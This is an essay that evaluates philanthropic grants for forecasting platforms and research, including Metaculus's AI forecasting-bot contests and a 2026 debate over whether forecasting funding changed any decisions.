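In July 2024 Metaculus began a series of contests for AI forecasters, or bots. It announced four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes, on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum. Every day the site would release five to ten yes-or-no questions and close them after 24 hours. Metaculus then compared a team of the best bots with its professional forecasters on a shared set of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) lists the scores so far, with negative scores meaning that the bots did worse than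 the professionals.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals still led in summer 2026, but chance could easily explain their small lead. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the top ten bots, which shows that many bots were still poor forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places that August in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete together. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, but the leaderboard is public.

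This changes the case for a service like Lagerros's. He set out to give researchers cheap access to skilled forecasters, who were scarce. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, and Metaculus covered only a small sample of questions of general interest. A researcher can now put their own question to a bot, though they still have to write the question well.

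### Did the forecasts change decisions about AI risk?

Evidence that a forecast changed a decision would include what someone planned to do, what the forecast was, and what they did instead. Neither Metaculus nor its main funders seem to have published such evidence for a decision about AI risk.

The funders mostly justified the grants by the benefits they hoped for. According to the *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) page of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, Open Philanthropy thought the $5.5 million would provide better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) predicted more accurate forecasts and better decisions, and the 2024 renewal repeated this almost word for word. Prieto studied the accuracy of the forecasts but didn't examine how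 anyone used them.

Metaculus wrote a series of questions with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, based on his newsletter about AI. The series brings forecasts to readers, who may find them interesting without acting on them. Habryka said that Metaculus had helped existential risk organisations answer important questions, which is closer to a practical use, but he didn't name any decision that followed.

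The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that there were none. Organisations rarely publish their internal reasoning, grant pages are short, and Lagerros's site was private by design. But Open Philanthropy itself makes many decisions about AI risk, and one good example would have strengthened the case for each renewal.

A likely reason is that most Metaculus questions aren't tied to a decision someone has to make. Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasting seems more valuable when someone commissions it for a specific choice, such as whether to start a company, and that most current forecasting lacks this context. Lagerros's plan at least began with the researchers who would use the answers.

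### How much credit the fund deserves

By the end of 2020, Metaculus had received $235,000 from the fund and Open Philanthropy, of which the fund gave $135,000. By 2024 the fund's share of their combined total was about 1%. The early money could have mattered far more than that share suggests if it paid for Besiroglu, and if having a full-time lead then made Metaculus a plausible recipient of millions of dollars. However, Habryka did not say that the money had paid for Besiroglu, and Open Philanthropy's $100,000 arrived only a few months after the fund's first grant.

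Open Philanthropy also came to support Metaculus independently of the fund. An outside adviser, Carl Shulman, recommended the 2019 contract, and the page for the $5.5 million grant says it followed that contract and doesn't mention the fund. Metaculus had about 10,000 users before the fund's first grant, so it would probably have survived without the fund's money, perhaps with fewer staff and slower improvements. The fund can reasonably take credit for helping a small site through two years of tight funding, but it deserves little credit for the bot tournaments, which began four years after its last grant in this period and had much larger backers.

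There is clearer evidence that the $27,000 grant to Lagerros made a difference. Posting as jacobjacob, he wrote that the grants from the fund and the Berkeley initiative were "counterfactually important for lots of stuff I write". That covers his work on AI questions and probably the experiment on Foretold, but the private site was already live when the fund's money arrived.

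## What the fund paid for next, and the later dispute over forecasting money

Platforms received about 40% of what the fund spent on forecasting and epistemics in 2019 and 2020. About $103,000 more went to tools, reference works and scientific practice, and up to $241,000 went to research. The research total depends on which grants are counted, because some of the research had little to do with forecasting.

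| Recipient | Purpose | Round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegan McCaslin | Research on AI forecasting and strategy | April 2019 | $30,000 |
| Roam Research | Note-taking software | August 2019 | $10,000 |
| Chris Chambers | Promoting Registered Reports, a journal format | August 2019 | $36,635 |
| Roam Research | Note-taking software | November 2019 | $20,000 |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | A toolkit for learning unfamiliar fields | November 2019 | $19,000 |
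| Tegan McCaslin | Research on AI forecasting and strategy | November 2019 | $40,000 |
| Pablo Stafforini | An encyclopedia of effective altruism | April 2020 | $17,000 |
| AI Impacts | Research on the future of AI | Summer 2020 | $75,000 |
| David Bernard | How accuracy changes with the length of a forecast | November 2020 | Up to $55,000 |
| Nuño Sempere | Research on forecasting and on when to spend money | November 2020 | $41,337 |

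### Tools and reference works

Roam's software automates the Zettelkasten method, in which a writer keeps each idea on its own index card and notes which other cards it relates to. Alex Zhu made the case for Roam in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* payout report. He admitted the system was hard to start using, but wrote that people who got started often found it extremely helpful. One researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, claimed the method had doubled his productivity. Zhu had at first doubted that Roam would ever have active users, but he was using it himself by the time he wrote the report. He disclosed that Roam's chief executive was a friend and former housemate.

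The second grant came less than three months later. Habryka (2019) wrote that by then many people at organisations in the fund's priority areas had started using Roam, and many had sent positive testimonials. He also wrote that Roam should now seek outside money, that it was in a good position to get it, and that the managers did not plan to support it again.

Habryka had taken nearly the opposite position with Gooen, not wanting him to commit early to running a business. The two positions are compatible if ordinary customers and researchers wanted much the same thing from Roam, though Gooen had found that the two groups wanted different things from Guesstimate.

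The grant to Chambers was for changing how journals choose papers. Under the Registered Reports format, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data, and the journal decides at that point whether to publish. Suppose 100 teams test a treatment that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of them will find a "significant" effect by chance, and if journals publish only those five, readers won't see the failures. Under Registered Reports, journals would publish the other 95 results too. Like a forecasting platform, the format makes people commit themselves before they know the answer.

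Its connection to the long-term future is less direct. That November, Habryka recommended another grant, to a writer on the history of progress, and argued that the work would be useful even if catastrophic risks turned out not to be the most important problem. He added that similar reasoning had led to the earlier grant for reproducibility in science.

Van Nostrand, the judge in the Foretold experiment, wanted to understand how people can quickly orient themselves in complicated fields such as history, including the causes of the Industrial Revolution and of civilisational collapse. Her toolkit was another way to address the shortage of researchers like her, by teaching more people to do her kind of research.

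Stafforini's encyclopedia had the least promising precedents. Several earlier attempts had never taken off or had lapsed, and his application didn't explain who would maintain this one. Jonas Vollmer, the adviser who argued for the grant in the April 2020 Long-Term Future Fund report, sent follow-up questions and suggested that Stafforini work with the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose existing reference site Stafforini had helped to write. Afterwards, Vollmer was confident in the writing but gave only a 35% chance that the project would be well maintained long term, which he thought was high enough. If an abandoned encyclopedia is worth nothing, paying $17,000 for a 35% chance of a lasting one is like paying about $49,000 for one that is certain to last, which still seems cheap.

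The managers rarely published a probability that a grant would succeed, so Vollmer's estimate is welcome. It would be hard to score, though, because he set no date and didn't say what would count as well maintained.

### Research on forecasting

The fund based McCaslin's second grant on testimonials and two sets of early drafts. One set compared evolution with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as ways of searching for good solutions. The other was about forecasting technology more than ten years ahead.

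AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies how and when advanced AI might develop, received about a fifth of its budget from the fund. Adam Gleave, a new fund manager, wrote in the fund's report that much of AI Impacts' work covered fairly obvious questions that, surprisingly, nobody else had looked into. He thought this was partly because academia does not reward summarising existing sources or working across disciplines. He expected the research to help funders decide which projects to support and when.

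Habryka had relied on Tetlock's work in 2019. In the November 2020 report of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), he wrote that the biggest problem with that work was its short timescales, which made it very unclear what it meant for forecasts beyond five years. To address this, Bernard proposed to study forecasts over 1 to 20 years.

Bernard also wanted to study forecasts of an action's impact, meaning the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Most of Tetlock's questions concerned states of the world, such as whether a government would fall, but someone choosing between grants needs to know their impact. A forecaster might correctly predict that 60% of the children in a district will finish school without knowing whether a scholarship programme raised that figure by ten percentage points or not at all. Bernard planned to use randomised trials, which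 measure impact by choosing at random who is offered a programme and comparing them with those who are not.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a result that seems to come from this project, citing it as "Rhys (2023)" (Bernard's full name is David Rhys Bernard). Participants forecast the effects of development programmes after two to nine years, with rewards for accuracy. Superforecasters' best guesses did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of academics who studied such programmes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who, like Lagerros, wants to use generalists, but the study may have missed a real difference, and both groups may have forecast poorly. The comparison also does not show how quickly accuracy falls with time, which the fund had paid to find out.

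Sempere's grant was for forecasting research with Gooen and for a model of how a social movement should divide its money between spending now, investing and recruiting. Matt Wage, who wrote up the grant, was most optimistic about the model. The grant covered a year from late 2020, so it probably paid for some of the time Sempere spent reviewing the fund's own earlier grants.

### Why the platform grants stopped

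The fund published two more reports in 2020 after the second Metaculus grant, and neither lists a grant to a forecasting platform. The grant closest to supporting a tool for group judgement was $50,000 to the Center for Election Science, which promotes a voting method that lets people choose as many candidates as they like. No manager explained why the reports include no platforms, so any explanation is an inference.

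One possible explanation is that the platform grants' main supporter was stepping back. Habryka had written the case for every platform grant since April 2019, and in April 2020 he told donors that he had become less excited about what the fund could add and would spend less time on it. Zhu, who had championed Roam, left early that year. But Habryka still wrote up grants in both later rounds, including Bernard's, so he hadn't lost interest in forecasting.

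Among the new managers, Gleave was doing a doctorate in technical AI safety and Asya Bergal worked at AI Impacts. The Long-Term Future Fund said it had looked for managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy because it expected more good applications in those areas. Some donors had been surprised by how much of the fund's money already went to AI risk. The managers stood by those grants, and the default split between funds was removed from the donation page so that donors had to choose this fund deliberately.

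The platforms also needed the fund less, since both Metaculus and Gooen's institute went on to raise far larger sums elsewhere. The managers planned to keep focusing on individuals and small projects, where bigger funders were less active. The reports do not list rejected applications, so it is also possible that no good platform applied.

### The larger funder closes its programme

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the main philanthropic funder of forecasting. Its Forecasting Fund paid for platforms, research on methods, AI tools to make predictions better or cheaper, tournaments on questions relevant to its other work, and projects that promoted forecasting for high-stakes decisions.

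Coefficient Giving closed the fund on 30 March 2026. It announced the closure in a short notice, without giving a reason or saying how much the fund had spent. It said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, and named one, Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting projects will therefore have to compete with other work on AI for at least some of their money. That probably favours forecasts about AI over general-purpose sites, though Coefficient Giving didn't say so.

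*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, an April 2026 post signed "Ben", gives the best available figure for the total, about $50 million over close to a decade. Ben calculated this as $10 million a year, but it is nearer $5 million. If his total is right, grants to Metaculus made up a little under a quarter of it, and the Long-Term Future Fund's $232,000 for platforms would equal less than half of one per cent.

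### The case against more funding

Ben was answering Marcus Abramovitch, who had posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) a couple of days earlier. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and had won a mid-five-figure sum betting real money elsewhere. He pointed out that he was arguing against his own interests, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful.

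He estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He argued that after that much spending, somebody should be able to point to decisions that were demonstrably better as a result, just as people working on other causes could point to hens out of cages and malaria deaths prevented. He thought forecasting had survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture, and because correcting a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge.

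Habryka had defended his 2019 grants partly by saying that success would take many failures. Abramovitch accepted that funding a string of long shots in the hope of one large success can make sense, but he wrote that a funder who reasons this way also has to stop when the large success doesn't arrive. He thus added a condition for stopping that Habryka's argument lacked, but he didn't say how much money or time would have been a fair trial.

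He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mainly buy them, by hiring teams or subsidising markets on important questions. Instead, he said, they had funded platforms and tools such as Gooen's Squiggle. Coefficient Giving's tournaments are a partial exception. Ben replied that paying for Wikipedia was a much better use of money than hiring teams of encyclopedia writers would have been, and that the same holds for forecasting sites. That is a good answer if enough people use the sites.

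The two men also disagreed about how many people used the forecasting sites. Ben thought that tens of thousands of people got information from Metaculus and Manifold every day and that the early funding had paid off enormously. Abramovitch believed that Manifold had taken about $6 million in investment and had cost about $6,000 per daily user, which implies roughly 1,000 daily users. Both could be right if most visitors read without taking part. But people can read a forecast without deciding anything differently, and Ben had no count of decisions that forecasts had changed. He agreed that tens of millions of dollars more would probably not bring a great return.

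Some of the supporters' estimates were of little help. One commenter guessed that the whole forecasting ecosystem lowers the chance of war between states by 0.1%, valued this at $1 billion a year, and conceded that nobody could ever measure the effect.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, gave the most detailed defence. Abramovitch had named the institute as a recipient of tens of millions of dollars. In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg wrote that the institute had advised senior US national security officials and that its research had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models. He could not share most of the details.

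He did give one example that outsiders can partly check. In a tournament on existential risk, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Their forecasts also showed that disagreements about AI's effects were not really about progress on those benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg wrote that the funder had told the institute the forecasts played a role.

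This is close to the kind of evidence that Metaculus and its funders never published, but the case is modest. The tournament was one influence among several, nobody knows whether Open Philanthropy would have acted anyway, and Open Philanthropy, which it influenced, was also a major funder of forecasting.

Rosenberg thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. Abramovitch replied that measuring them was still possible. He wanted the institute to estimate what each better decision was worth and how much more likely the research had made it. In a hypothetical example, research that makes a $20 million improvement five percentage points more likely is worth $1 million, which can be compared with its cost. He offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private cases. He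 also warned Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting tend to overrate it.

Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it, and he was unsure whether it would be large enough in future. He had also been underwhelmed by how experts and superforecasters did on AI, since they often underestimated progress on benchmarks. Prieto had found the same error in Metaculus forecasts. One commenter complained that superforecasters paid for by Open Philanthropy had been much further off than the commenter was on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another suggested that forecasters make such errors because they often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, and most people choose poor comparisons for advanced AI.

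These errors weaken the case for a service like Lagerros's, since people with excellent records on other subjects may not forecast AI as well. They are less of a problem for anyone who wants to find out whose views on AI to trust. An organiser of a yearly survey, in which hundreds of people forecast AI progress a year ahead, wrote that it had two aims, which were to find out whose views to trust and to show how progress compared with expectations. It was not meant to inform decisions directly. The organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, with perhaps 20 to 60 more hours from helpers, and considered even that a borderline use of time.

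### Habryka in 2019 and in 2026

Habryka also commented on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He wrote that he consulted Manifold and other prediction markets every week when making decisions, and that he was confused by the claim that people didn't. His recent examples included election odds and a market on whether Anthropic, an AI company, would make another big revision to its safety policy.

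Abramovitch asked Habryka to name a decision he had made differently. Habryka replied that he had used markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, the conference venue his organisation runs, and to decide on emergency supplies and how many escape bags to keep packed. He had also built a website that would text subscribers if the market probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%. Abramovitch found this interesting but did not change his mind.

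Habryka decided in advance what he would do at a given probability, which strengthens the example. But the market he relied on has a known tendency to price catastrophes too low, because traders have little reason to bet on an event that would make their winnings worthless. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear attack is 4%, and that money would lose all value in a quarter of those cases. Traders then care only about the 3% chance of an attack after which they can still spend their winnings and the 96% chance of no attack, so the price is 3/99, or about 3%. Anyone using such a market to plan an evacuation should set a slightly lower threshold to compensate.

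This is much less than the large-scale collaboration Habryka had hoped for in 2019. In the 2026 exchange he defended forecasts as a convenience for people who already know what they are deciding, calling their value "mundane utility". A short reply in a comment thread doesn't show that he gave up the larger hope. But he could support only the smaller claim with examples, and none of them came from a platform he had recommended for a grant in 2019 or 2020.
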